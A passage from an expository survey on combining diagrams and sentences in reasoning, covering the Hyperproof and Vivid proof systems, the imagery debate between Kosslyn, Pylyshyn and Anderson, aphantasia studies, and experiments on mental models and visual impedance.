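| 4 | Apply, with the second premise | Board for case 1: b is now a large tetrahedron |
| 5 | Assume | Board for case 2: a is a small tetrahedron |
| 6 | Apply, with the third premise | Board for case 2: b is now a large tetrahedron |
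| 7 | Exhaust, with step 2 | The two cases cover every possibility |
| 8 | Merge | Board: a is a small bag again, and b is a large tetrahedron |
| 9 | Observe | Sentence: b is a tetrahedron |

The proof needs both formats. None of the sentences places a to the left of b, so step 1 has to come from the board. Nothing on the board connects the shapes of the two blocks, so steps 4 and 6 have to use sentences.

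After step 2, the student knows that a is a cube or a tetrahedron but can't draw that, because the bag can stand for any of the three shapes. The information stays in the sentence until Exhaust uses it in step 7. The merged board in step 8 also allows three arrangements, one for each shape of a, although only two are possible.

Hyperproof can also be used to prove that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. Suppose a student wants to show this for "a is a cube". She draws a as a small tetrahedron and b as a large one, then applies a rule called Check Truth of Assumptions. The program confirms that all three premises are true on this board, where "a is a cube" is false, so the conclusion doesn't follow. In a proof system that only derives sentences from other sentences, a logician normally has to leave the system to show this, by describing a situation that makes the premises true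 and the conclusion false. In Hyperproof, the board is such a description and is part of the proof. *Logical Reasoning with Diagrams & Sentences*, the expanded textbook for the program by Barker-Plummer, Barwise and Etchemendy, teaches proofs of consequence, nonconsequence, consistency and independence together.

The textbook also has a chapter with axioms for shape, size and location, which show what the board supplies without extra premises. Suppose you know that a is neither a cube nor a tetrahedron. On the board, it must then be a dodecahedron. In pure first-order logic, you can't conclude this without a premise that every block has one of the three shapes, because a could otherwise be a sphere.

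Ruth Eberle's dissertation, *Diagrams and Natural Deduction* (1995), formalised Hyperproof's syntax and semantics, showed that its major rules of inference are valid, and proved completeness results for four subsystems. The validity results therefore cover more of the program than the completeness results do. This seems better for students than the reverse, because an unsound rule would teach mistakes, while a missing rule would only make some exercises impossible.

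### Sets of possible values

Hyperproof only handles blocks on a board, and it can draw only some kinds of partial information. Arkoudas points out that it can show that a block's size is unknown, but not that the block is medium or large. Vivid, which he introduced in 2005, removes both limits. Bringsjord and Arkoudas (2009) presented it as a general framework for problems that combine diagrams and symbols.

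Vivid represents each diagram formally as a system state. A state has a finite number of objects, such as two clocks, and attributes, such as hours and minutes. For each object and attribute, it contains the set of values that are still possible. If you know that a clock shows a time after 2:30 and before 3:00 in the morning, the hour set is {2} and the minute set is {31, …, 59}. If you know nothing about the time, the sets contain all 24 hours and all 60 minutes. A state in which every set has one member is called a world.

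Vivid gives each sentence one of three truth values in a state. A simple sentence is true if it holds for every choice of values from the sets, false if it holds for none, and unknown otherwise. Suppose clock 1 shows 9:12 or 13:12 and clock 2 shows 8:27. The sentence "clock 1 is ahead of clock 2" is true, because both 9 and 13 are greater than 8. The sentence "clock 1 shows an afternoon time" is unknown.

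For longer sentences, Vivid uses rules from the logician Stephen Kleene. "P and Q" is true if both parts are true, false if at least one part is false, and otherwise unknown. Because these rules use only the values of the parts, they can leave a sentence unknown even when it must be false. For example, "Clock 1 shows an afternoon time, and clock 1 does not show an afternoon time" is a contradiction, but it comes out as unknown when both parts are unknown. The rules never give a wrong answer, because a sentence that is true or false in a state keeps that value however the remaining possibilities turn out.

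Each point in a Vivid proof has a current state and a set of sentences that the reasoner may use. Four rules are the most important.

**Observe** lets the reasoner write down any sentence that is true in the current state.

**Thinning** lets the reasoner remove values from the state by citing sentences. For each set that shrinks, the checker constructs a state in which that set contains only the removed values and all the other sets are as they were before the step. At least one of the cited sentences must be false in that state. In Arkoudas's example, clock 2 shows 5:45 and clock 1 shows 4:28, 5:28 or 6:28. Given the sentence "clock 1 is ahead of clock 2", the reasoner may remove the hours 4 and 5 from clock 1, because the sentence is false in the state where clock 1's hours are just {4, 5}.

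**Widening** adds values and so loses information. This is useful when two branches of a proof have reached slightly different states and need to end in the same one.

**Cases** splits the current state into several more specific ones. The checker verifies that, given the cited sentences, the new states cover every possibility. If the same sentence or state follows in each case, the reasoner may conclude it. A reasoner can also split on a sentence of the form "P or Q", so a case analysis can start from a diagram or a sentence and end in either.

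The block puzzle shows why thinning alone isn't always enough. In Vivid, the reasoner can use the first premise to remove "dodecahedron" from a's possible shapes, leaving {cube, tetrahedron}, which Hyperproof had no symbol for. She then wants to reduce b's shapes to {tetrahedron}. For thinning to work, a premise must be false in the alternative state, where b is {cube, dodecahedron} and a is still {cube, tetrahedron}. But in that state it is unknown whether a is a cube, so the second premise is unknown rather than false, and the third is unknown for a similar reason. Thinning therefore fails, even though the conclusion follows. If she splits a's shape into two cases, one of the premises becomes false in each alternative, and thinning succeeds in both.

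Arkoudas proved by induction on proof length that Vivid is sound. The argument for thinning is by contradiction. Suppose the real situation fits the old state and makes the cited sentences true, but doesn't fit the new state. The real situation must then contain some value that the reasoner removed, so it fits the alternative state for that value. But one of the cited sentences is false in that alternative state, and a false sentence stays false when the details are filled in. That sentence is therefore false in the real situation, which contradicts the assumption. Arkoudas's paper has no completeness theorem.

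### Two clocks, seven hours apart

To vary Arkoudas's example, suppose clock 1 shows hour 13, 14 or 15 and clock 2 shows hour 6 or 7. You also have the sentence "clock 1 is seven hours ahead of clock 2". The table gives how many hours clock 1 is ahead for each pair of hours.

| | Clock 2 shows 6 | Clock 2 shows 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock 1 shows 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Clock 1 shows 14 | 8 | 7 |
| Clock 1 shows 15 | 9 | 8 |

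Thinning removes 15 because its row has no 7, so the sentence is false for clock 1 at 15 whichever hour clock 2 shows. The new state has {13, 14} for clock 1 and {6, 7} for clock 2.

Thinning can go no further, because each remaining row and column contains a 7, so every remaining hour could be the right one. The state still allows four pairs, although only two of them, 13 with 6 and 14 with 7, satisfy the sentence. A state has a separate set of hours for each clock, so it allows every combination of those hours and can't record which ones go together.

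So you have to keep the sentence. Suppose you later learn that clock 2 shows 7. If you still have the sentence, you can thin clock 1's hours to {14}. If you discarded it because you had already put its information into the diagram, both 13 and 14 remain possible. Vivid's thinning rule keeps the sentences it uses.

You can also make the link visible by using the cases rule to split the state into one with 13 and 6 and another with 14 and 7. The checker accepts the split because the omitted combinations, 13 with 7 and 14 with 6, both make the sentence false. In both cases you can observe the sentence "clock 1 shows 13 or clock 2 shows 7", so you may conclude it. That sentence was unknown in the state with four pairs.

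A different framework could store the permitted pairs directly, but the lists would quickly become large. For ten clocks with three possible hours each, a Vivid state needs 30 entries, while a complete list of the combinations could have 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Separate sets keep the state small but lose the connections between objects, so sentences have to supply them. This is a stronger reason for using two formats than the convenience of drawing, because it applies even when a program never draws anything.

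### What it costs to check a proof

Arkoudas compares Vivid with NDL, a language for proofs that contain only sentences. A program can check an NDL proof of size n in O(n log n) time, so doubling the proof's length slightly more than doubles the time. Checking a Vivid proof can take far longer, because the checker has to consider the possibilities that the sets leave open.

Arkoudas's main example, a run of mergesort, shows how the work grows. Mergesort sorts a list by repeatedly halving it until every piece has one number, then merging the pieces in order. The diagram of the run has ten places for lists, from the unsorted list at the top to the sorted list at the bottom. You know that the final list is [1 2 5 8], which leaves 24 possible inputs. You also know that the last of the four one-number pieces is [1] and that the list formed by merging the last two pieces contains 8.

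The third piece must contain the 8, since the fourth doesn't. It can't be longer than the fourth, because mergesort never makes the left half longer than the right, so it is [8]. The right half of the input was therefore [8 1]. The left half must contain 2 and 5, so the input was either [2 5 8 1] or [5 2 8 1]. The formal proof in Vivid has six thinning steps and then two cases, and it cites general rules about mergesort as sentences.

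To check the thinning step that puts the 8 in the third piece, the program has to test the rule that a merged list contains just the numbers in the lists it came from. The rule applies to any three places in the diagram, which gives 10³ = 1,000 combinations. Each place with a question mark has 65 possible lists, so one combination could need up to 65³ = 274,625 tests, and one line of proof could need nearly 275 million in the worst case. Arkoudas expects the actual number to be much smaller, because the program can stop and answer "unknown" as soon as it finds one choice of lists that fits the rule and one that doesn't.

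In the worst case, the number of combinations still grows exponentially, because each further "for any place" in a rule multiplies it by ten. Arkoudas's procedure for checking a case split has the same problem, since it goes through every list that picks one object and one attribute for each case. The mergesort diagram has ten objects with three attributes each, which gives 30 choices per case, or 900 lists for two cases and 24.3 million for five. A cleverer procedure might avoid many of these.

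The comparison with NDL is a little unfair to Vivid, because an NDL author does the searching and spells out every small step, while a Vivid author can combine many steps in one line and leave the search to the checker. A Vivid author can also reduce that search. In the mergesort proof, she could first derive the merging rule for the three places that matter and then cite only that, which adds four lines but removes the search through 1,000 combinations. A careful author can therefore often avoid the exponential worst case. Still, the formal results don't support the idea that diagrams reduce the work of checking. Larkin and Simon's reader saved effort with a pulley diagram in which every item was fully determined, whereas the extra work in Vivid comes from items that are not.

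Vivid also needs two programs outside its logic because it works on states, not drawings. One turns drawings into states, and the other turns states back into drawings. Arkoudas expected these programs to take most of the effort in any practical use. The soundness theorem doesn't cover them, so if the first program misreads a smudged 3 as an 8, the conclusion can be false even if every later step is valid. The two programs must also be exact inverses, which not every type of drawing allows. For example, Euler circles can't show a state in which every combination of three out of four examinations is taken by some student but no student takes all four.

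Because of this separation, Vivid may not have an analogical representation at all. A state that lists the possible hours of each clock looks more like a database than a clock face. Sloman's test is whether the reasoning uses the layout, and Vivid's rules never use it. They would be the same if the clocks were digital or if nobody drew them. Vivid therefore shows how to combine sentences with the information in a diagram, which falls slightly short of combining them with the diagram itself. Hammer's and Shin's rules, by contrast, apply to the drawings, because their proofs add and erase crosses and shading. How far one could automate the conversion for arbitrary formats is a separate problem.

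*pyVivid; A Concrete Framework for Mechanized Diagrammatic Reasoning* (Marton, 2016) presents the first general implementation of Vivid, written in Python. Marton used it to check proofs in special relativity, including one that clocks move out of step, and let other programmers add their own kinds of diagram.

### Checking a proof and finding one

Hyperproof and Vivid check proofs that people write. A proof checker can confirm that adding diagrams leads to no errors, but it gives no evidence that diagrams help people or programs find proofs faster. Arkoudas suggested extending Vivid to search for proofs, but left that for later work.

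GROVER, a program that Dave Barker-Plummer and Sidney Bailin described in 1992, has the opposite strengths. It extracts information from a diagram and uses it to plan a strategy for an ordinary theorem prover, which then produces a proof written entirely in sentences. Arkoudas writes that GROVER reportedly proved the Schröder–Bernstein theorem, which was well beyond the automatic provers of the time. The theorem states that if each of two sets can be matched one-to-one with part of the other, then the two sets can be matched one-to-one with each other. GROVER's diagrams are aids to discovery, as Tennant thought diagrams should be, and they seem to have been very good ones. Whether a diagram helps to find a proof is therefore a separate question from whether it is part of the proof.

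Mateja Jamnik's program DIAMOND, which Arkoudas also discusses, shows how much work it can take to turn a convincing picture into a valid proof. One of its theorems is that the first n odd numbers add up to n². For n = 4, the picture is a square of 16 dots. The dots along the top and right edges form an L of 7. Removing them leaves a smaller square, whose L has 5 dots. The next L has 3, and one dot remains, so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Most people are convinced by this that the theorem holds for every n, but the drawing only proves it for 4.

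DIAMOND asks the user to do a few such proofs for particular numbers, then tries to generalise them into a procedure that would produce the proof for any number. It must then prove that the procedure is correct. No method can decide whether a procedure is correct in every case, so DIAMOND sometimes fails to reach an answer. Arkoudas prefers to build the generality into the diagram from the start, as Hyperproof does with its paper bags and Vivid with its sets.

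Validity also reveals little about how people think. Oberlander and colleagues compared the proofs of two students who answered the same Hyperproof examination question. The board showed three blocks in a row, of unknown size and shape, and the students had to work out the shapes from three sentences. One student repeatedly assumed a fairly complete board and checked that it made the premises true, then gathered these boards at the end. The other worked with vaguer boards, split them into cases within cases, and used the Apply rule to fill in what followed. The second proof was longer and more deeply nested.

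Both students reached all four goals, and the program accepted both proofs. A logic that permits both proofs can't show which is closer to the way people ordinarily reason, or whether either student pictured anything like a board when the screen was off. People also often draw false conclusions from true premises, which a sound system never does.

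## Do people think in more than one format?

People draw maps and write sentences, but psychologists have argued since about 1970 over whether they also have both formats in their heads, in what is called the imagery debate. One side held that a visual image is a distinct kind of mental representation, laid out somewhat like the scene it shows. The other held that the mind stores what people see in the same sentence-like form as the rest of their knowledge, which psychologists call "propositional". Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, describes a proposition as something that can be true or false, follows rules about what is well formed, and is abstract, so it isn't tied to the words of any particular sentence. A propositional theory therefore doesn't claim that people think in English.

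The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn defended mental images as a form of representation. His paper *On the Ontological Status of Visual Mental Images* contrasts two ways to represent a ball on a box. The proposition ON(BOX, BALL) has a separate sign for the relation. An image has no such sign, and can show "on" only by showing both the ball and the box. Kosslyn drew on Sloman's work for this contrast, but also required images to capture continuous changes of shape, which Sloman had said analogical representations need not do. Kosslyn thought images might be laid out only in the way that a grid in a computer's memory is, and didn't claim that there is a screen in the head.

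### Turning and scanning

Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published the best-known evidence for mental images in 1971. They showed people pairs of drawings of angular objects built from cubes and asked whether they showed the same object or mirror images. People took about one second when both objects faced the same way. The time rose linearly with the angle between the objects, to more than four seconds at 180 degrees. Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning it flat on the page. People seemed to be rotating something in their heads at a steady speed.

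Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, studied how people scan mental images. In one experiment, people memorised a map with seven places on it, positioned so that each of the 21 pairs was a different distance apart. They then pictured the map, concentrated on one place, and reported when they could "see" another that the experimenter named. The time they took increased linearly with the distance between the two places.

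A program following a chain of linked statements, like the pointers in the height list, could also take longer to reach distant items, because it would pass more items on the way. But Kosslyn and his colleagues found that longer distances took more time even when the same amount of material lay in between, and that distance had no effect when people could answer without consulting the image.

Kosslyn found a different kind of result when he asked people about parts of animals. People who used an image took longer to find a cat's claws than its head, because claws are small. People who didn't use an image confirmed that cats have claws faster than they confirmed that cats have heads, because claws are more strongly associated with cats. A single store of facts about cats could produce both results only if people read it in two different ways.

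### Simulating what you would see

Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of picture theories, thought that such results reflected what people know, not how their minds are built. *Mental imagery* (Pylyshyn, 2002) illustrates this with a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, but the order reverses after one particular sequence. The box's wiring doesn't explain this pattern. The pulses spell English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the same box transmitted words in another language, the pattern would be different.

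Pylyshyn argued that people in imagery experiments use their tacit knowledge, which they may be unable to put into words. They know that looking from one side of a map to the other takes longer than looking from one place to a neighbouring one. If an experimenter asks them to imagine doing it, they re-create what would happen, including how long it would take. Someone who claimed to have imagined a whole performance of the Minute Waltz in five seconds would have misunderstood the request.

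Pylyshyn tested this by changing the task. He and Liam Bannon showed people a map with a light at each place, where turning on one light turned off another. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light come on. The distance between the lights had no effect on how long this took. In another experiment, people concentrated on one place on an imagined map and then gave its compass direction from a second place. They had to attend to the second place, as in Kosslyn's task, but again distance had no effect. In an earlier paper, from 1981, Pylyshyn argues that instructions can also change the results for mental rotation.

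These experiments show that scanning time is not a fixed property of mental images, but they leave open what format people use when they simulate a scan, since someone could work out how long a glance would take from either a picture or a set of sentences. Kosslyn's team had also reported that distance had no effect when people didn't need to inspect the image, which both sides could explain.

Pylyshyn's general test was whether a result changes sensibly when people's beliefs or goals change. If it does, the result is probably not due to the mind's fixed machinery. If it doesn't, the cause could be either fixed machinery or a belief that people kept after being told it was false. Later evidence often fits both theories. For example, Borst and Kosslyn (2008), in *Visual mental imagery and visual perception*, found that the time to scan a pattern of dots rose with distance at comparable rates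 whether people imagined the pattern or looked at it. Kosslyn could explain this by a layout that images and perceptions share, and Pylyshyn by people's knowledge of how looking works.

Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge is not a complete explanation, and that only knowledge about the brain could settle the question. They also complained that it was unclear what theory Pylyshyn was proposing. Pylyshyn had indeed defended only a "null hypothesis", that reasoning with images uses the same kind of representation as any other reasoning but is about how things look. He added that he didn't really believe it, but claimed that nobody had yet said clearly how images are different.

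### Why behaviour alone can't decide

Anderson had already argued that experiments like these could never settle the matter. He divided any theory of thinking into a set of possible representations and three processes: encoding (E), which turns a stimulus (S) into a representation; transformation (T), which turns one representation into another; and decoding (D), which turns a representation into a response.

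Suppose that one theorist explains some behaviour with pictures, and a rival wants to explain it with sentences. The rival needs a translation f that turns each picture into a different sentence, and an inverse f⁻¹ that turns each of these sentences back into its picture. The rival can then define three new processes:

- E\* encodes the stimulus directly as the sentence f(E(S)).
- T\* is f T f⁻¹, which means translating the sentence into a picture, applying T, and translating back.
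- D\* is D f⁻¹, which means translating the sentence into a picture and applying D.

If the picture model starts with picture P and turns it into Q, the sentence model starts with f(P) and turns it into f(T(f⁻¹(f(P)))) = f(T(P)) = f(Q). Its response is D(f⁻¹(f(Q))) = D(Q), the same as the picture model's. The two models go through matching steps, so they also take the same total time if each step takes as long in one model as in the other.

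Anderson used an example from experiments by Lynn Cooper and Shepard to answer the objection that the sentence model seems to draw a picture at every step. In the experiments, people decided whether a tilted letter was a normal R or a mirror-image one. The picture model stores the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, turns it a little at a time until it is upright, and compares it with a stored R. The sentence model stores a list of the letter's line segments, with their lengths, the angles between them and their directions from the letter's axis. It turns the letter by changing only the directions. If each step is 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes 12 steps in either model, and no step in the sentence model involves a picture.

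Anderson thought that making the sentence model add up 120 degrees in small steps was no more arbitrary than making the picture turn slowly. This seems right if the picture is a grid in memory. The sentence model could add 120 degrees all at once, and a program could likewise compute the final position of every cell directly, although a real object would have to pass through the angles in between.

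The argument comes close to making Sloman's concession about well-organised sentences a theorem, because a difference in procedures can always offset a difference in format. This holds only if the translation between formats loses no distinctions, so a theory that uses only pictures can't mimic every theory that uses sentences. No single printer table can represent "exactly two printers have F1", for instance. Anderson claimed that a theory using sentences and one combining pictures with strings of words can mimic each other. To match the timing as well, a sentence model that translates back and forth must run its parts faster, because it has more work to do at each step. Anderson accepted that better knowledge of the brain might one day rule that out.

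Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. He denied that an invertible function always connects the states of two rival theories, and held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* explains that Pylyshyn thought the best evidence for choosing between programs with the same behaviour was "relative complexity evidence", which compares how hard different problems are for people with how much work they take in each program. Under Anderson's theorem, a rival theory can match any such pattern, but it may need a separate assumption for each new task, and after enough of these it stops being credible.

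Anderson agreed that simplicity and efficiency could count, but found that they supported different answers. One abstract code for everything would be simplest, because it would need only one set of laws. In his own experiments, memories of faces and of verbal descriptions interfered with each other similarly, which fits a single code. But programmers had found it inefficient to handle everything in one format. Early versions of the programming language Lisp had only lists, and later versions added arrays, which suit pictures, and strings, which suit sequences of words. Anderson found this a compelling reason to think that people have three codes, for spatial, verbal and abstract information. He also saw little hope of proving which code was which.

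### Rotation without pictures

People with aphantasia, who report that they can form no visual images or only very faint ones, illustrate Anderson's argument. Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024), in *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, gave them two rotation tasks, one with block shapes like Shepard and Metzler's. The aphantasic participants were slower than other people but more accurate, and their response times also rose in a straight line with the angle of rotation. They tended to describe analytic strategies, while other people mostly described turning the object. A straight-line rise in response times is therefore poor evidence that someone is turning a mental picture.

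People with aphantasia may not think only in sentences. Phillips, in *Aphantasia reimagined*, argues that many of them lack images of how objects look but can still imagine where things are. Researchers disagree about whether people with aphantasia have images without being aware of them. Purkart, Delem and colleagues (2025), in *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?*, concluded from an experiment that didn't rely on introspection that they can't generate images. But *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes a study by Liu and Bartolomeo in which participants answered questions such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. People with aphantasia answered as accurately as others but more slowly, except on questions about spatial layout. Liu and Bartolomeo suggested that they had usable images without consciously experiencing them.

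### Rules or models

Psychologists who study deduction have had a similar dispute that doesn't involve pictures. Lance Rips, Martin Braine and David O'Brien argued that people have mental rules of inference, such as one that derives "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". If so, a problem should be harder when its proof needs more steps or rules that are harder to use. Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people build mental models, each representing a possibility that the premises allow, and look for one in which the conclusion is false. On this view, a problem should be harder when it has more models, and people should make mistakes when they overlook some.

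Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird tested the two accounts in 1989 with problems about layouts, such as this one:

- A is on the right of B.
- C is on the left of B.
- D is in front of C.
- E is in front of B.

Suppose people are told that A is on the right of B, C is on the left of B, D is in front of C, and E is in front of B, and are asked how D is related to E. Only one layout fits, with C, B and A in a row from left to right, so D is on the left of E. If the first premise is instead "B is on the right of A", the row could be C, A, B or A, C, B, but D is still on the left of E in both. If people reason with rules, the two problems should be equally hard, because the last three premises are enough to get the answer in each. But people did worse on problems with more than one layout, as Johnson-Laird's theory predicts. A rule theorist can reply that people don't know in advance which premise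 is useless, and may waste more effort on it in the second problem.

Johnson-Laird's theory also predicts a type of confident mistake. Suppose that only one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

In one problem, people are told that only one of several statements about a hand of cards is true, then asked whether there can be an ace in the hand. Nearly everyone says yes, but an ace would make the first two statements true, so the correct answer is no. According to Johnson-Laird, people model what makes each statement true and leave out what makes the others false. Sound rules would never lead to "yes", so a rule theorist has to suppose that people misread the instructions or also use some unsound rules. This error seems to be the best evidence for mental models, though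 it is more directly about which possibilities people consider than about the format in which they store them.

Mental models are partly analogical and partly symbolic. Johnson-Laird calls them iconic, meaning that their structure corresponds to the structure of what they represent. Two cards in a model can stand for two cards in a hand, but nothing in the layout can stand for "not". A model without an ace shows that there is no ace only if the reasoner treats the model as complete. Johnson-Laird therefore lets models contain a symbol for negation, which works like the shading in a Venn diagram. If his theory is right, people use layouts and arbitrary symbols together even in a simple problem about cards.

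### When pictures get in the way

If people reason with images, problems that are easy to picture should be easier to solve. Earlier experiments had disagreed about this, and Knauff and Johnson-Laird (2003), in *Reasoning and the Visual-Impedance Hypothesis*, suspected that researchers had confused visual detail with spatial layout. "The hat is above the cup" is easy both to picture and to represent as a bare arrangement of two items. "The hat is dirtier than the cup" is also easy to picture, but the picture consists mostly of visual detail that doesn't help in working out an order. Knauff and Johnson-Laird predicted that relations like "dirtier than" would slow people down.

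Students rated how easily different relations brought to mind a vivid image or an abstract layout. "Cleaner" and "fatter" were visual but not spatial, "above" was both, and "smarter" and "better" were neither. In a second set of ratings, "ancestor of" and "further north" were spatial but hardly visual. All the puzzles were about the same few animals, so only the relations differed.

The first experiment used 36 puzzles, half of which had valid conclusions. In one, people read that the cat is smarter than the dog if the ape is smarter than the cat, and that the ape is in fact smarter than the cat. They then judged whether the ape must be smarter than the dog. In the second experiment, 24 people judged 32 simpler chains, such as "The dog is cleaner than the cat. The ape is dirtier than the cat", followed by a conclusion about the dog and the ape.

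| Kind of relation | Example | Average time, first experiment (ms) | Average time, second experiment (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial only | ancestor of | not used | 3,516 |
| Visual and spatial | above | 2,456 | 3,736 |
| Neither | smarter than | 2,643 | 3,814 |
| Visual only | cleaner than | 3,365 | 4,482 |

Correct answers took about 0.7 seconds longer for visual relations than for relations that were neither visual nor spatial, an increase of 27% in the first experiment and 18% in the second. Overall accuracy was 71% and 74%, and it did not depend on the kind of relation.

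Knauff and Johnson-Laird concluded that people reason with abstract layouts and that irrelevant images slow them down. The slowdown counts against the idea that people answer by inspecting a realistic picture, and against the view that images have no effect on thinking. But the evidence for layouts is weaker. People reasoned slightly faster about spatial relations than about "smarter than", but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. A mental image of a dirty cat could also distract someone who reasoned entirely with sentences.

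If mental images cause the delay, people who don't form them should not show it. Damien Le Clézio, Maël Delem and colleagues tested this in *The impact of mental images on reasoning*, using puzzles about the letters A to D. According to the Aphantasia Network's *Do Mental Pictures Slow Reasoning Down?* (2026), the 57 people with typical imagery took about 2.4 seconds longer on relations that are easy to picture, such as "cleaner". The 47 people with aphantasia took perhaps 1.7 seconds longer, but the evidence was too uncertain to show whether they slowed down at all, or whether they slowed down less than the others. If the delay turns out to be the same in both groups, something else about words like "cleaner" must cause it.

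### Evidence from the brain

Knauff and Johnson-Laird also reported a study in which 12 men had their brains scanned while they listened to the same kind of puzzle. All four kinds of relation produced activity in parietal areas, towards the back of the brain, that help to represent space. Only the visual relations produced additional activity in areas that process what things look like. This fits their account, but the men took 2.1 seconds on visual relations and 2.0 on the others, a difference that was not reliable. So the scans suggest that words like "cleaner" call up images, but the study did not show that the images slowed these men down.

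In 2000, the neuroscientist Vinod Goel and colleagues compared syllogisms with and without meaningful content. Syllogisms about familiar things such as dogs and pets activated areas in the left temporal lobe, which deal with meaning. Syllogisms of the same form that used only letters, such as "all P are B", activated parietal areas instead. The experiment shows that different areas are involved, but not that people use sentences for familiar subjects and diagrams for abstract ones. Familiar content may bring in memories and beliefs whatever the format, and parietal areas do other work besides representing space. *The Reasoning Error About Reasoning* (Wu, 2026) also describes Goel's later review of 28 scanning studies, in which deductive problems about relations tended to involve the right parietal cortex and those about categories tended to involve left frontal areas.

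Some psychologists had argued that people think in two codes because the brain's right half is better at spatial tasks and its left half at verbal ones. Anderson replied in 1978 that both halves could store propositions, with different subject matter or different procedures for using them. He thought a neuroscientist could settle the format only by observing something like a grid on the brain's surface that matched a picture of the object. Pylyshyn argued in 2002 that even the newer evidence about the visual areas did not settle the question, because an area can take part in both seeing and imagining without displaying a picture in either case.

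Researchers have also studied whether people need language to reason. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed the evidence in 2024 in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought*. The language network, a set of brain areas usually on the left side, responds when people understand or produce sentences, but it responds little when healthy people do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some people who have lost almost all their language after brain damage can still do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles and reason about causes. These findings are strong evidence that people do not do all their reasoning in English or another natural language. Thought could still have a sentential format, because propositions in Anderson's sense are not English sentences, and other parts of the brain may handle them.

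### One format, several, or a different question

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a sentence-like mental code a language of thought. Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defended the idea in 2023 in *The Best Game in Town*. They listed six properties that tend to occur together in such a code: separate parts, parts that stay the same in different roles, predicates applied to arguments, logical operators such as "not", abstract content, and usefulness in many kinds of inference. They found signs of this cluster in vision, in infants and other animals, and in adults solving logic problems. They don't claim that everything in the mind has this format, and they accept that people may also have picture-like representations. Their theory is therefore compatible with thought using several formats, but not with thought using only images or only learned associations.

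It seems most likely that people think in several formats, mainly because this explains the different results with the fewest special assumptions. A store of layouts explains why the number of possible arrangements affects difficulty, and why many people who lack visual images still have spatial skill. Something like sentences is needed to represent "not" and vague information such as "exactly two printers". Vivid images seem to be an addition that only some people have. Anderson's theorem doesn't affect this argument, which rests on simplicity, but an equally simple theory with one format could defeat it.

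Some researchers think that the question of format is a distraction. Popov (2026), in *Are Cognitive Representations Propositional, Analog, or Something Else?*, points out that a neural network can learn symbol-like states for one task and smooth, map-like ones for another, and prefers to ask how learning produces such structure. Wu proposes asking which structural properties a system of representations has. There are four:

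- **Operability** means that the reasoner can get at the parts separately. From "all dogs are mammals", for instance, it can replace "dogs" with "cats" and leave the rest alone.
- **Consistency** means that a term keeps its meaning through a chain of reasoning.
- **Structural preservation** means that relations survive each step, so that "all A are B" and "all B are C" still lead to "all A are C".
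- **Compositionality** means that arrangement matters, so that "all dogs are mammals" differs from "all mammals are dogs".

Wu argues that deduction needs all four properties in full, whereas generalising from examples can work with less. Mental rules need them because a rule can't apply to "if P then Q" unless the P in it is the same P as in the other premise. Mental models need them too, since a model is useless if its tokens change identity halfway through. Wu takes this agreement between rival theories as evidence that the four properties are real requirements. Wu's most direct evidence comes from the mistakes of AI models up to early 2025, which are now out of date and were never evidence about people. Wu accepts that the evidence from child development and brain scans is only indirect.

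Wu's four properties could help explain whether someone reasons reliably, but not how much effort the reasoning takes. The ordered list (a b c d e) has all four. A reasoner can pick out each name, each name keeps its meaning, removing names preserves the order, and (a b) differs from (b a). Four jumbled statements about who is taller, together with the rule for combining them, have all four properties too. Yet it takes much less work to find out from the list whether b is taller than e. Someone who remembered the five people as a list would be as accurate as someone who remembered the statements and the rule, but faster.

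## Do people reason better when they have both diagrams and sentences?

A diagram on paper can help people reason whatever format they think in, so experiments with drawn diagrams avoid most of the imagery debate. A diagram might help for at least three reasons. It may reduce search by putting related facts together, as in Larkin and Simon's pulley problem. It may limit what can be expressed, as Stenning and Oberlander proposed, so that the reasoner doesn't have to deal with vague or irrelevant possibilities. Or it may record information that people would otherwise have to remember.

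The last two reasons apply best to different problems. Memory should matter most when the facts leave many possibilities open, but ordinary diagrams are worst at showing open possibilities. Barwise and Etchemendy thought sentences were usually better for "or" and "not", which is partly why Hyperproof has both formats.

### Puzzles with "or"

Bauer and Johnson-Laird (1993), in *How Diagrams can Improve Reasoning*, tested diagrams on this unpromising kind of problem. In one problem, people were told that Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, or both, and that Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, or both. They were then asked what follows.

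Suppose that Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, or both, and that Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, or both. If Julia is in Atlanta, both statements are true wherever Raphael and Paul are, which gives four possibilities. The fifth possibility is that she isn't, in which case Raphael must be in Tacoma and Paul in Philadelphia. So Julia is in Atlanta, or Raphael is in Tacoma and Paul is in Philadelphia. People find this conclusion very hard to draw, and in Johnson-Laird's theory the difficulty comes from the number of possibilities. If "or both" becomes "but not both" in each statement, only two possibilities remain.

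In the first experiment, the diagrams showed people inside ovals that stood for cities. A box meant "or both", and a crossed circle meant "but not both". People drew correct conclusions for 28% of the problems presented as diagrams and 32% of those presented as sentences, so the diagrams didn't help. Bauer and Johnson-Laird thought this was because the symbols were arbitrary and the diagrams didn't show anyone outside a city.

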